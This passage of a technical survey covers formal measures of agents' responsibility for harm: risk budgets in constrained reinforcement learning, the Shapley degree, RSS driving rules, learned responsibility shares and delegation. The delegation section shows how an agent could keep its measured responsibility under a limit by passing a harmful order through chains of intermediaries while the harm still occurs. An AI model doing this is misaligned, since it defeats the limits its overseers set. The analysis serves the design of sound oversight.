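where δ is the old allowance, Q(s, a) is the lowest expected cost achievable after taking action a in state s, and V(s′) is the lowest achievable from the new state s′. The courier starts with 2 percentage points more than she needs, and she keeps those 2 points whatever the weather. Her allowance is 18 per cent if it snows and 2 per cent if it does not, which averages 10. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that an agent that takes only actions it can afford, meaning those with Q(s, a) no higher than δ, always has one available and keeps its expected total cost within the original limit. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) derives a carried allowance called "risk-to-go" and tests it on Haviv's example.

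Soft tracking can be stricter than the original limit. In the shortcut example, the courier's allowance is 10 per cent whether or not the shortcut opens, because she can avoid all risk in both cases. She can therefore never take the 20 per cent risk, even though the original limit allowed it on average. This result follows from the definition but is not in the paper. Soft tracking removes the conflict between the limit before and after the toss, but the courier loses the time she would have saved.

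That loss was small in Brahmanage and Kumar's experiments. In a grid world where they could calculate the best strategy, their method matched it when moves were certain and earned slightly less when moves sometimes went wrong. On 21 simulated robot tasks, where the agent had to learn from recorded data, the method's average cost was 57 per cent of the limit. Three of the four rival methods exceeded the limit on average, and the fourth earned slightly less reward than theirs.

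### What the agent has to remember

An agent that follows a linear program's strategy from start to finish needs to know only the current state and the step number, not how much risk it has already taken. It needs to remember more if it changes its plans along the way, or if the limit must hold in every possible course of events.

In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) study limits that an agent must never exceed. Suppose a robot can dust a shelf on each of two days. Each dusting has a 10 per cent chance of breaking a vase, and the robot must never break more than one. If it remembers the first day, it can dust again on the second unless it broke a vase, which gives 1.9 dustings on average. If it does not remember and nothing in the state records the damage, it can safely dust only once. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from forgetting can be arbitrarily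 large even with one state, two actions and two steps.

The remedy is to add the total cost so far to the state, after which ordinary planning methods work. The problem is still NP-hard, since it includes the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag) as a special case. It becomes manageable when costs have few digits, because the total can then take only a limited number of values.

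Researchers have used this remedy in several forms. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) adds a counter for how many more units of damage the agent is still allowed to cause. *Saute RL* (2022) tracks the remaining safety budget, so one trained agent can work with different budgets.

Yu and colleagues extend the method to an agent that has no final deadline and must learn how its environment behaves. The state records how far the agent has exceeded its permitted total, and the penalty for any further excess rises with that amount, up to a maximum. They prove that the excess after T steps grows roughly in proportion to √T, which is about 1,000 after a million steps, leaving aside constants and logarithms. The average excess per step shrinks towards zero, but the proof sets no fixed limit on the total.

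The two logics of responsibility described earlier, PATL+R and PATL-SR, assume memoryless strategies, so they can represent a carried allowance only if the modeller adds it to the state. An allowance between zero and 10 per cent, tracked to a tenth of a percentage point, would multiply the number of states by about 100. Agents in these models see the full state, so each would also know how much allowance the others had left. The extra memory could also lower the unavoidable minimum, as it did for the driver crossing the road, and so raise an agent's degree of responsibility for the same behaviour.

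### Why the Shapley degree does not add up

An allowance carried from step to step works only if the quantity it limits adds up over time. The probability of any harm is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step (Boole's inequality), and the expected number of accidents is exactly the sum of the expected numbers at each step. Mu and Najib make two false claims about their degree of responsibility that, if true, would help an agent track it in the same way.

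The claim they call *monotonicity* concerns outcomes where one includes the other, such as an accident within one delivery and an accident within 40. If the wider outcome is avoidable, meaning that some strategy keeps its probability below 1, an agent's degree of responsibility for it should be at least as high as for the narrower one. Suppose the courier always takes the fast route, with a 5 per cent risk, when she could always take the careful route, with a 1 per cent risk. Her degree for an accident within *k* deliveries is 0.99ᵏ − 0.95ᵏ:

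| Deliveries | Chance of an accident, careful route | Chance of an accident, fast route | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.401 | 0.306 |
| 40 | 0.331 | 0.871 | 0.540 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.994 | 0.360 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.007 |

The degree rises until the fortieth delivery and then falls towards zero, although the outcome is avoidable throughout. These figures and the other examples below follow from the published definition but are not in the paper. The proof correctly shows that every group's value is at least as high for the wider outcome. But the degree depends on the differences between these values, which can shrink while the values grow.

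The degree of responsibility falls because an accident is almost certain anyway over a long enough horizon, which also explains the odd results for the refitted machine. A limit on the degree is therefore ineffective, since the courier could comply by counting over a longer period. A limit of 0.1 would forbid her from always taking the fast route over any horizon from 3 to 229 deliveries, but allow it over 230 or more.

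A lower degree of responsibility over a longer horizon is sometimes right. Suppose an old wall is sound today but has a 90 per cent chance of collapsing tomorrow, and a worker knocks it down today. Her degree of responsibility is 1 for the wall being down today but only 0.1 for it being down by tomorrow, which seems fair. The courier's case is different because accidents can happen repeatedly. Over 500 deliveries, the courier can expect to cause 25 accidents instead of 5, but the chance of at least one hardly changes.

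*Sub-additivity* is the claim that an agent's degree of responsibility for "A or B" is never more than the sum of its degrees for A and for B. If this were true, an agent could limit its responsibility for harm occurring at any time by limiting its responsibility for harm in each period separately.

Suppose a depot has two vans, and one of them, nobody knows which, will cause an accident on any day when it is used. A manager has to book a van for each of two days in advance. If she books the same van twice, there will be an accident on both days or on neither, with equal probability. If she books a different van for each day, there will be an accident on exactly one of them. On each day taken separately, the chance of an accident is 1/2 whatever she does:

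| | Accident on day 1 | Accident on day 2 | Accident on at least one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same van twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Different vans | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Degree for booking different vans | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If she books different vans, her degree of responsibility is zero for each day but 0.5 for an accident on at least one day. An agent could therefore keep its degree at zero in every period and still be responsible for making harm certain.

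The lowest value of a sum is at least the sum of the lowest values, but Mu and Najib's proof of sub-additivity assumes it is at most that sum. For example, a shopper who has to buy bread and milk at the same shop pays at least as much as someone who buys each wherever it is cheapest, and may pay more. The proof also repeats the mistake of drawing conclusions about degrees from the sizes of the group values.

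They also claim that the degree for either of two outcomes happening is exactly the sum of their separate degrees if the two can never happen together and it is possible to avoid both. The old wall is a counterexample here too. The worker's degree is 1 for the wall coming down today and 0 for its coming down tomorrow, but 0.1 for its coming down on either day. These counterexamples don't affect the definition of the degree or the properties that support the bound on risk for a single outcome, but they show that the degree for one period or horizon is a poor guide to the degree for another.

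### What an agent can limit step by step

Counting harmful events avoids both problems if there is only one agent. Each time the courier takes the fast route, she adds 0.04 to her excess, the expected number of accidents above the unavoidable minimum, so her excess is 1.6 after 40 deliveries and 20 after 500. The manager should expect one accident whichever vans she books, so her excess is zero each day and in total. A single agent's total excess is never more than the sum of its excesses for each period, because the lowest achievable total is never less than the sum of the lowest achievable totals for each period. Limits for each period therefore limit the total, as long as two accidents count as twice as bad as one.

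With several agents, an agent's degrees of responsibility for each period can add up to less than its degree for the whole horizon, so no agent can rely on them to limit its own share. Suppose a worker breaks two pumps, and unless they are mended, one will cause a flood today and the other tomorrow. A colleague has time to mend only one, and mends the first. If we apply the Shapley calculation to the expected number of floods, the worker's degree is 0 for today and 0.5 for tomorrow, but 1 for both days together. The colleague could have prevented either flood but not both, so his degree is 0.5 for tomorrow and 0 for both days together. The sum of all the agents' degrees over all periods still limits their total responsibility.

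A single agent can track its responsibility exactly by measuring each decision's effect over the whole horizon. Whenever it acts, it calculates how much the action raises the lowest probability of harm it can still achieve. Soft tracking subtracts this same increase from the spare allowance. The expected sum of these increases is Mu and Najib's degree of responsibility for the whole horizon. For the manager, booking different vans produces an increase of 0.5, which is counted when she makes the booking, although her degree for each separate day is zero.

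The horizon still matters if the charges are based on the probability of at least one accident. At the start of 500 deliveries, choosing the fast route once raises the lowest achievable probability by less than 0.0003, because an accident is so likely anyway. If the charges are based on the expected number of accidents, the charge for the same choice is 0.04 however many deliveries remain.

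## How do rules for self-driving cars keep a vehicle free of blame?

The courier's risk added up because every route carried some danger. A driver can avoid this build-up with a rule that always leaves her able to keep following it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) propose rules of this kind in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, and call them *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). They developed the rules at Mobileye, a driving technology company.

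A car that follows RSS can still be in a crash. On a busy motorway with traffic on every side, it can't stop other cars from hitting it. It could be sure of avoiding this only by staying parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore set a weaker goal, that the car should never be to blame for a crash.

The researchers prefer rules to test drives because testing would take too many miles. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once every million hours, and the researchers want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. To demonstrate this on the road, a company would have to drive for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the software.

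Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an interpretation of the *duty of care* in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It expresses five everyday driving principles mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

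### The safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. The distance between them is *safe* if the rear car can avoid a collision even when the front car brakes as hard as the rules assume any car will, and the rear car speeds up during its reaction time and then brakes only as hard as the rules require.

Let the rear car's speed be v and the front car's w. The rear car's reaction time is ρ, its highest acceleration is a, and its weakest permitted braking is b. The front car's hardest braking is B. By the time the rear car starts to brake, it has travelled vρ + ½aρ² and its speed is v + aρ. A car that brakes steadily from speed s at rate b needs a distance of s²/2b to stop. The safe distance is the rear car's total stopping distance minus the front car's:

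d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. It is enough to compare the places where the cars stop. Because the front car brakes harder, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped.

For example, let both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² by the rear car and braking of at most 8 m/s² by the front car:

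- While it reacts, the rear car covers 10 + 0.375 = 10.375 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s.
- It then needs 21.5²/8 = 57.78 metres to stop.
- The front car stops within 20²/16 = 25 metres.

The safe distance is 10.375 + 57.78 − 25, or about 43 metres.

### Why the guarantee has no time limit

A situation is *dangerous* when the distance between the cars is less than the safe distance. The rear car must then make the *proper response*. During its reaction time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the situation is still dangerous.

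The proof that this works is by induction. It starts at a moment when the distance is safe. The cars cannot collide unless the situation first becomes dangerous, and when it does, the gap is still just large enough for the worst case. The proper response therefore brings the rear car either back to a safe distance or to a standstill, without a collision. From a standstill, the car waits for a safe distance before it moves. Either way, the distance is safe again when the car drives on, so the same argument covers the next dangerous situation, and the guarantee does not weaken however far the car drives. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for forward motion with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

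The car works out the highest acceleration it may use with respect to each other road user and obeys the strictest limit. This is possible because the duties never conflict. For instance, RSS does not require a car to speed up when another vehicle approaches fast from behind, because the car may have to brake for the one in front at the same time.

A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. Two cars can collide only if both distances are unsafe, so each car responds to whichever became unsafe last. A car that cuts in too close has to stop moving sideways. If it doesn't, the other car must brake or swerve, provided that this causes no other accident.

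Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users respond properly, there are no collisions. Parker and colleagues' theorem about clean plans has the same form. Clean plans rarely exist, but a car can follow RSS in ordinary traffic because RSS lets it ignore some of the things other drivers might do.

### What the car has to assume

The most important assumption is the limit on the front car's braking. In the worked example, the formula gives these distances for different limits:

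| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 35 m |
| 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| No limit | 68 m |

If the rear car assumes that the front car will brake at no more than 8 m/s², and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car can hit it at about 6 m/s without having broken any rule. With no limit on the braking it had to allow for, the rear car would have to treat every car in front as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, since these values determine what drivers may expect of one another.

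The engineering association IEEE (2022) has since published IEEE 2846, a standard that sets out a minimum list of such assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider when they build safety models for automated driving. The standard does not prescribe RSS, and an IEEE companion paper describes how several formal models use the assumptions. IEEE guidance published in April 2025 explains how to choose and check the numbers. In a May status report, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment that adds scenarios and types of road user. The approved draft was already on sale, and the final version was due in the summer. The working group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber.

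The formula also needs a minimum value for the car's own braking. A designer can choose a lower value for wet or snowy roads, but at the icy junction the brakes may not work at all. No distance is then safe under RSS, whether the chance of brake failure is small or large.

The car must also perceive its surroundings correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want perception errors to cause at most one death per billion hours of driving, and propose that at least two independent systems should detect every object. If each system fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testing each system separately also takes far less data than testing them together. But fog or low sun can affect several sensors at once. Unlike the driving rules, perception also carries a risk that adds up over the hours driven. A million cars that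 each drive an hour a day cover a billion hours in less than three years.

Even the best sensors can't detect every road user, because some are hidden from view. RSS lets a car assume that hidden vehicles keep to a reasonable speed, since otherwise it could never pull out from behind a building. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that there are still no collisions if everyone follows the rules. Their proof covers only road users hidden behind other road users, although one of their examples is a car hidden behind a building.

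### Who decides what counts as blame

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it did not make the proper response. A car that follows the rules is therefore blameless by definition, and the value of this result depends on how RSS defines responsibility.

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and a car approaches on green. RSS allows the car to drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS, because it followed the rules. But it would be passively responsible in Parker and colleagues' sense, because it could have prevented the accident by driving more slowly.

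Most people would probably agree with RSS about the pedestrian. But the rules could keep a car blameless in a city where such accidents happen every day. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations, points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

Some crashes have no clear culprit. Suppose a driver is following another car at a safe distance when that car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The driver behind has no room to swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. She is not responsible, because she was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance too. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the crash, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether he is to blame.

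### Learning the shares from human drivers

A car that guards against everything other drivers might do is too cautious, but fixed assumptions about their behavior may not match how people drive. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses recorded traffic to estimate how drivers share the work of avoiding each other.

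The method is based on a *control barrier function*, a formula for the remaining safety margin. For two cars, the margin is the smallest distance there would be between them in the next second if neither changed speed or direction, minus 0.4 metres. The method lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it nears zero, so it never falls below zero.

Suppose the margin is 10 metres and may shrink by at most 5 metres per second. With equal shares, each car may shrink it by up to 2.5 metres per second. If the car behind bears more responsibility, its limit might be only 1 metre per second, and the limit for the car in front 4. Cosner and colleagues prove that the cars stay safe if each keeps to its limit and the limits add up to no more than the total allowed.

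They trained a neural network on traffic in Boston to find the strictest shares that the drivers' actions still respected. It gave more responsibility to a car behind another, and to a car waiting at an intersection while another crosses. They then tested the shares in 120 simulated scenes of 10 seconds each, with a car that they had made reckless by adding extra acceleration. A safety filter corrected the car's actions according to one of three rules:

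| | Assume the worst of others | Equal shares | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0.83% | 2.5% | 0.83% |
| Time off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance score | 290 | 309 | 308 |
| Recorded human driving that broke the rule | 44% | 8.1% | 9.5% |

The learned shares gave about the same progress as equal shares, with fewer safety violations. But the percentages correspond to one violation in 120 scenes for learned shares and three for equal shares, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The safety theorem also requires every driver to keep to their share, and the last row shows that human drivers often did not.

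Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define an agent's share of responsibility as its willingness to depart from what it wants to do. Each agent's penalty is its weight times the square of its departure, and the model assumes that agents stay safe by making the changes with the smallest total penalty. If two cars with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 have to decelerate by a total of 4 m/s², the first decelerates by 3 m/s² and the second by 1 m/s², leaving aside a correction term.

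They applied the model to people who swapped lanes in a driving simulator. Slower drivers usually let faster ones go first, so the model made the faster car less responsible for safety. This is a fair description of what the drivers did, but a self-driving car that used it as a rule could reduce its duty by speeding. When both cars started side by side at the same speed, which driver went first varied, and the model learned equal shares for every situation.

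Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, allow for such variety by estimating a probability for each possible division of responsibility. They used five minutes of drone recordings from one intersection. Different versions of their model predicted the cars' positions over the next second with an average error of 0.18 to 0.22 metres. Predicting that every driver would do what the researchers assumed they wanted gave an error of 0.41 metres, and a similar model that predicted movements without using shares of responsibility had an error of 0.14 metres. The shares therefore capture something about how the drivers interacted, but nobody can check them directly, because no recording contains the true shares. Two of the five versions gave every car the same share in every scene.

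### Measuring how one road user limits another

Drivers can also impose on each other without coming close to a crash. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, measure how many safe options one agent takes away from another. They compare the agent's action with the move that others would normally expect of it, the *move de rigueur*. The score is

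(safe options after the expected move − safe options after the actual move) / safe options after the expected move.

In one example, two agents stand in a lane on a grid, and each is expected to stay put. If the first agent stays, the second has six moves that avoid a collision. If the first steps towards the second, that leaves only five of the six, so the first agent's score is 1/6, or about 0.17. If the second agent steps away, the first has five safe moves instead of four, so the second agent's score is −0.25. A move with a positive score counts as assertive, and one with a negative score as courteous.

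*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to agents that can choose any acceleration up to a limit. In one example, a robot that cuts in front of a pedestrian scores 0.3, and the pedestrian who slows down for it scores −0.1. Speeding up is not always assertive. In another example with crossing paths, an agent that accelerates gets out of the way sooner and scores −0.2, while one that slows down blocks the other agent and scores 0.1.

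An agent can use these scores to plan. George and colleagues had one of eight agents in a scene calculate its score towards each of the others for a range of accelerations. The best acceleration depended on whether the agent minimised its average score or its worst one. They assumed that the agent could predict the others' actions correctly, and they consider the calculation too slow for use on the road.

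An agent that makes the expected move always scores zero, so whoever chooses that move decides what is blameless. George and colleagues suggest using the proper response from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as the expected move. A car would then get credit for departing from the rule in a way that helps others, whereas under RSS any departure can make it responsible. The score also treats all options alike, so a robot that blocks the one direction a pedestrian wants to take scores no worse than one that blocks the same number of moves she would never make.

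The measure can also miss responsibility that agents share. If two agents close in on a third from opposite sides and leave it no safe move, each scores zero, because the other alone would have trapped it. The three men who pushed the car off the cliff escaped passive responsibility in the same way. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) therefore also scores groups, by replacing all the members' actions at once with their expected moves. In one scene, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians. Its individual score is positive towards only three of them, but it also restricts the other four in combination with one of the pedestrians. Scoring groups makes the search longer, since seven road users can form 127 groups that might be restricting an eighth.

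## What happens to a bound when the agent acts through other agents?

Unlike a self-driving car, a software agent can delegate work to other agents or launch new ones. If delegating lowers its responsibility for the same harm, a limit on that responsibility may no longer prevent the harm.

None of the main frameworks includes a move that creates an agent. Baier and colleagues, Parker and colleagues, and Mu and Najib all fix the list of agents before the game begins. To model one agent launching another, a modeller must therefore list every agent that might ever exist and keep each one inactive until another agent's move activates it. In Mu and Najib's games, a dormant agent would have only one action, waiting. An agent that is never launched makes no difference to any group, so its degree of responsibility is zero and the other agents' shares don't change. But the list must be finite, and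 each extra agent on it doubles the number of groups in the Shapley calculation.

### Passing an order down a chain

Suppose a program at a haulage firm orders a driverless lorry with faulty brakes to set out. The order passes through several other programs, each of which can forward or cancel it. If all *n* programs, including the first, forward it, the lorry is certain to crash.

Calculating Mu and Najib's degree involves holding the programs to their actual strategies one after another. The lowest achievable probability of a crash stays at zero while any program is still free to cancel the order, and rises to 1 when the last program is held to its strategy. Each program comes last in one *n*th of the possible sequences, so each has a degree of 1/*n*.

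A limit of 0.1 forbids the first program from sending the order straight to the lorry, because its degree of responsibility would be 1. If it sends the order through nine intermediaries instead, all ten programs stay within the limit and the lorry still crashes. The earlier bound on the total risk still holds, but for ten agents at this limit it allows a rise of 1, which rules out nothing.

Dividing the work has the same effect as passing it on. If a harmful job has ten necessary parts and a different program does each one, every program again has a degree of 0.1.

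The first program's degree can fall even when the intermediaries are bad at stopping harm. Suppose the first program can always withhold the order, but each intermediary would catch a faulty order only 10 per cent of the time if it tried, independently of the others. The first program's degree is 0.65 with nine such intermediaries and just under 0.1 with 99. It falls because 99 weak checks would together almost certainly have caught the order, even though nobody carried them out. These figures, and those for the other lorry examples below, follow from the published definitions but are not in the papers.

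### Launching several delegates

Suppose the first program launches *m* delegates, any one of which can send the lorry out, and all of them do. A group can ensure the crash only if it contains the first program and at least one delegate. The first program therefore makes the difference unless it joins before all the delegates, which happens in one out of every *m* + 1 orders, so its degree is *m*/(*m* + 1). A delegate makes the difference only if it joins second, after the first program, so its degree is 1/(*m*(*m* + 1)).

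A modeller could also leave the delegates off the list and describe what they do in the rule that determines the next state, as one would for the lorry's engine. The first program is then the only agent with a choice, and its degree is 1. For ten programs in all, the results are:

| | First program | Each other program |
|---|---|---|
| Chain in which every program must forward the order | 0.1 | 0.1 |
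| Nine delegates, any one of which is enough | 0.9 | 0.011 |
| Other programs treated as part of the environment | 1 | – |

Adding delegates raises the first program's degree of responsibility, while adding intermediaries lowers it. An agent seeking a low degree would therefore build a chain of intermediaries. Even with only three delegates, each delegate's degree is just 1/12, so a limit of 0.1 would allow all three to act.

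The last row also applies to the chain, where it multiplies the first program's degree by ten. Mu and Najib's definition does not determine whether a program is an agent or part of the environment. The degree also depends on when the calculation starts. Suppose nobody can recall a delegate after its launch, and the calculation starts after the launch. If the delegate is part of the environment, the crash is already unavoidable and the first program's degree is zero.

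### Verdicts that do not shrink

Under a yes-or-no test, every program in the chain is passively responsible because it could have prevented the crash by cancelling the order. Adding more programs to the chain doesn't reduce the responsibility of any of them.

Passive responsibility misses redundant delegates. If several delegates send the lorry out, any one of them could have held back and another would still have sent it, so only the program that launched them is passively responsible. Contributive responsibility covers the delegates too, because it requires an agent only to be a needed member of some group whose actions were enough to cause the crash. The launching program and any one delegate form such a group, and the delegate is needed because the program alone is not enough.

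Before anyone acts, the two verdicts agree, as they did for the three men at the cliff, so every delegate also anticipates passive responsibility. An agent that accepts no anticipated responsibility therefore cannot avoid it by delegating.

But such an agent can hardly delegate anything, because in Parker and colleagues' model it has to treat every plan its delegates could follow as possible. If a delegate can cause a crash that would not otherwise happen, the agent takes on anticipated responsibility by launching it, however unlikely the crash is. Like the car that never moves, the agent avoids responsibility by not doing the job.

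### Counting an agent and its delegates as one

One remedy is to treat an agent and the agents it controls as a single player. Baier and colleagues do something similar when they test what a group can guarantee. If the haulage firm controls every program in the chain, merging the firm with its programs gives it a degree of 1, however many programs it uses.

Merging agents before the calculation gives a different result from adding up their shares afterwards. Suppose the firm runs nine of the ten programs, and an independent depot runs the tenth. If the programs count separately, each has a degree of 0.1, so the firm's shares add up to 0.9. If the firm counts as one player, it and the depot have 0.5 each, since either could have stopped the lorry. Without merging, the depot's degree would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 just because the firm had added eight intermediaries. Merging therefore also prevents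 an agent from lowering others' responsibility by delegating.

Under Baier and colleagues' construction, a merged player also knows whatever any of its members knows. If one program reads the report on the brakes, the firm counts as knowing what the report says. This removes an incentive to keep information from the program that gives the orders. But the construction is too strict if the programs could not have shared the report in time, as with the two guards who could not talk to each other.

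The harder problem is deciding who controls whom. One rule would assign every agent to whoever launched it. This works for a simple chain, but an agent can also hire delegates that somebody else launched, or launch one that later takes orders from others. Another rule would assign every agent to whoever it obeys, but a delegate may obey two firms, and the Shapley calculation requires each agent to belong to exactly one player. A delegate may also occasionally refuse orders. If being able to refuse made it independent, a firm could lower its degree by using delegates that can refuse but rarely do.

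Shi and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes*, mention a more general objection to holding groups responsible. Several agents may have no common goal, intention or knowledge, and no way to communicate, so there is little reason to treat them as a single agent.

A designer could avoid some of these questions by dividing the limit instead of merging the agents. Suppose the first program has an allowance of 0.1 and must give part of it to every program it launches, so that the allowances always add up to 0.1. The degrees of responsibility add up to the whole rise in the probability of harm. If every program keeps to its allowance, that rise is therefore at most 0.1, no matter how many programs there are. In the chain of ten, at least nine programs would exceed their allowances by forwarding the order.

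This approach fails if a delegate ignores its allowance, and it does not stop the first program from using existing agents that have allowances of their own.

### Harm for which nobody is responsible

Pavel Naumov and several co-authors study how the structure of a decision affects who is responsible for the result. They use the strict reading of "could have prevented", which requires a strategy that works whatever the others do. When a harm occurs, there is a *responsibility gap* if no individual meets this condition and *diffusion of responsibility* if more than one does.

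The chain produces diffusion because every program in it could have stopped the order. A gap appears if two delegates are already running, nobody can recall them, and either can send the lorry out, because each delegate can hold back but can't make the other do so.

Changing the order of moves can remove a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give the example of a salsa team of Ann, Bob and Charles. The rules require a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour, and each dancer has a red, a white and a blue one. Suppose neither man matches Ann. If the dancers chose without seeing one another's choices, nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chose first, then Bob, then Charles, both men are responsible, because each could have matched her. If Ann chose last,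 she alone is responsible.

Other gaps remain no matter which agent acts first. In many US states, a prisoner on death row can receive clemency only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If the board decides first and refuses, it could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused too. After the board's refusal, the governor can no longer grant clemency. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed if the governor decides first.

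Finding these problems in a large system can be hard. When a logical formula describes the decision compactly, Jiang and Naumov show that checking that there is no diffusion is Π₂-complete and checking that there are no gaps is Π₃-complete. These classes are in the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, whose first level contains NP and coNP. Checking that a decision has neither problem is Π₂-complete, so it is easier in this sense than checking only that there are no gaps.

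### Tracing responsibility upwards

Shi and Naumov close the clemency gap by recognising a second kind of responsibility, for *seeing to* an outcome. An agent sees to an outcome if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that power throughout, and removed the last chance of avoiding it. A board that refuses clemency is responsible in this sense for the prisoner's execution. Shi and Naumov prove that if only two agents take part and each sees every move, at least one of them is responsible in one sense or the other for any outcome that was not inevitable.

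With three or more agents, gaps can return. Shi and Naumov then ask who is responsible for the gap itself, or for the fact that another agent is responsible. If a negligent guard lets a prisoner escape and the prisoner kills someone, the prisoner is responsible for the murder and the guard is responsible for the prisoner's responsibility. They suggest that this *higher-order responsibility* could link an autonomous machine to its designers without anyone having to decide that the machine and the designers form a single group.

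In a finite game tree where every agent sees every move, repeatedly asking who is responsible for the gap always closes it eventually. This takes fewer repetitions than there are possible outcomes. When agents cannot see one another's moves, a gap may never close. In matching pennies, for example, asking the question leads back to the same situation.

Even when the method finds someone responsible, it may not be the agent that delegated the work. In one of Shi and Naumov's examples, a manager chooses between two assembly lines, and any worker on either line may ruin the product. Suppose each line has three workers. If the third worker ruins the product, she is responsible, because she was the last who could. If the second does, nobody is responsible for the damage, since he could not have guaranteed that the third would not ruin it. But he is responsible for this gap in responsibility, which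 he could have avoided by passing the product on intact. If the first worker ruins it, nobody is responsible for the damage or for that gap, but the first worker is responsible for the second gap. By these definitions, the manager is not responsible at any level, because whichever line he chose, its first worker might have ruined the product.

The manager is not responsible because he had to choose one of the lines. If he could have refused the job, he could have prevented the damage and would be responsible. A program choosing among several unreliable delegates is in the same position only if it must use one of them.

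### One decision-maker or several overseers

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that a decision process in which agents act in turn and see all earlier moves avoids diffusion altogether only if every path through it reaches an agent that can bring about any of the possible results alone. They call this an *elected dictatorship*. With two agents, one of them must have this power from the beginning.

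Giving one agent this power is necessary but not sufficient. The US Congress can reject a bill, or pass it and then override a presidential veto, so it can secure either result from the start. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) treats shared responsibility as an advantage. A decision has *k-oversight* if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. Two-oversight protects against one faulty or rogue agent, because a second agent also has a chance to prevent the harm.

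Who controls which steps matters more than how many agents there are. In one example, there are three lakes and three factories, and each factory is next to two of the lakes. The factories take turns dumping waste into one of their two lakes, and the fish in a lake die if two factories choose it. The first two factories can leave the third with no safe choice, and then no factory is responsible. Merging the first two into one company leaves this gap in responsibility, but merging the last two closes it, because the new company can always keep the lakes safe after seeing the first factory's choice.

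Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control gives *k*-oversight, some division among just *k* agents does too. The proof gives every point in the decision a rank. Harmful outcomes have rank zero, a single step never lowers the rank by more than one, and at every decision point there is a step that does not lower it. If the decision starts at rank *k* or higher, it can reach harm only by passing through every rank below. Agent 1 controls all points of rank 1, agent 2 those of rank 2, and so on. Harm occurs only if all *k* agents choose to lower the rank, so any one of them can prevent it. An algorithm finds suitable ranks, or shows that none exist, in polynomial time.

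Every agent in this construction can prevent the harm alone, as in the chain. If they all let the harm happen with certainty, each of the *k* agents has a Shapley degree of 1/*k*. Adding overseers therefore gives the system more chances to stop a harm, but it also makes it easier for each overseer to do nothing and stay within a fixed limit.

Another approach is to judge delegates against the job the team gave them. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) use causal models to assign degrees of responsibility when an agreed team plan fails. As Parker and colleagues explain, the plan lists the tasks each agent is expected to carry out, and assigning responsibility for its failure is NP-complete in general. This approach suits cases where a delegate fails to do its part, but it helps less with the lorry, where every program did what the plan required.

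### What teams of AI agents did

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents that look after safety when they work alone still do so in a team. It compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The comparison covered five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

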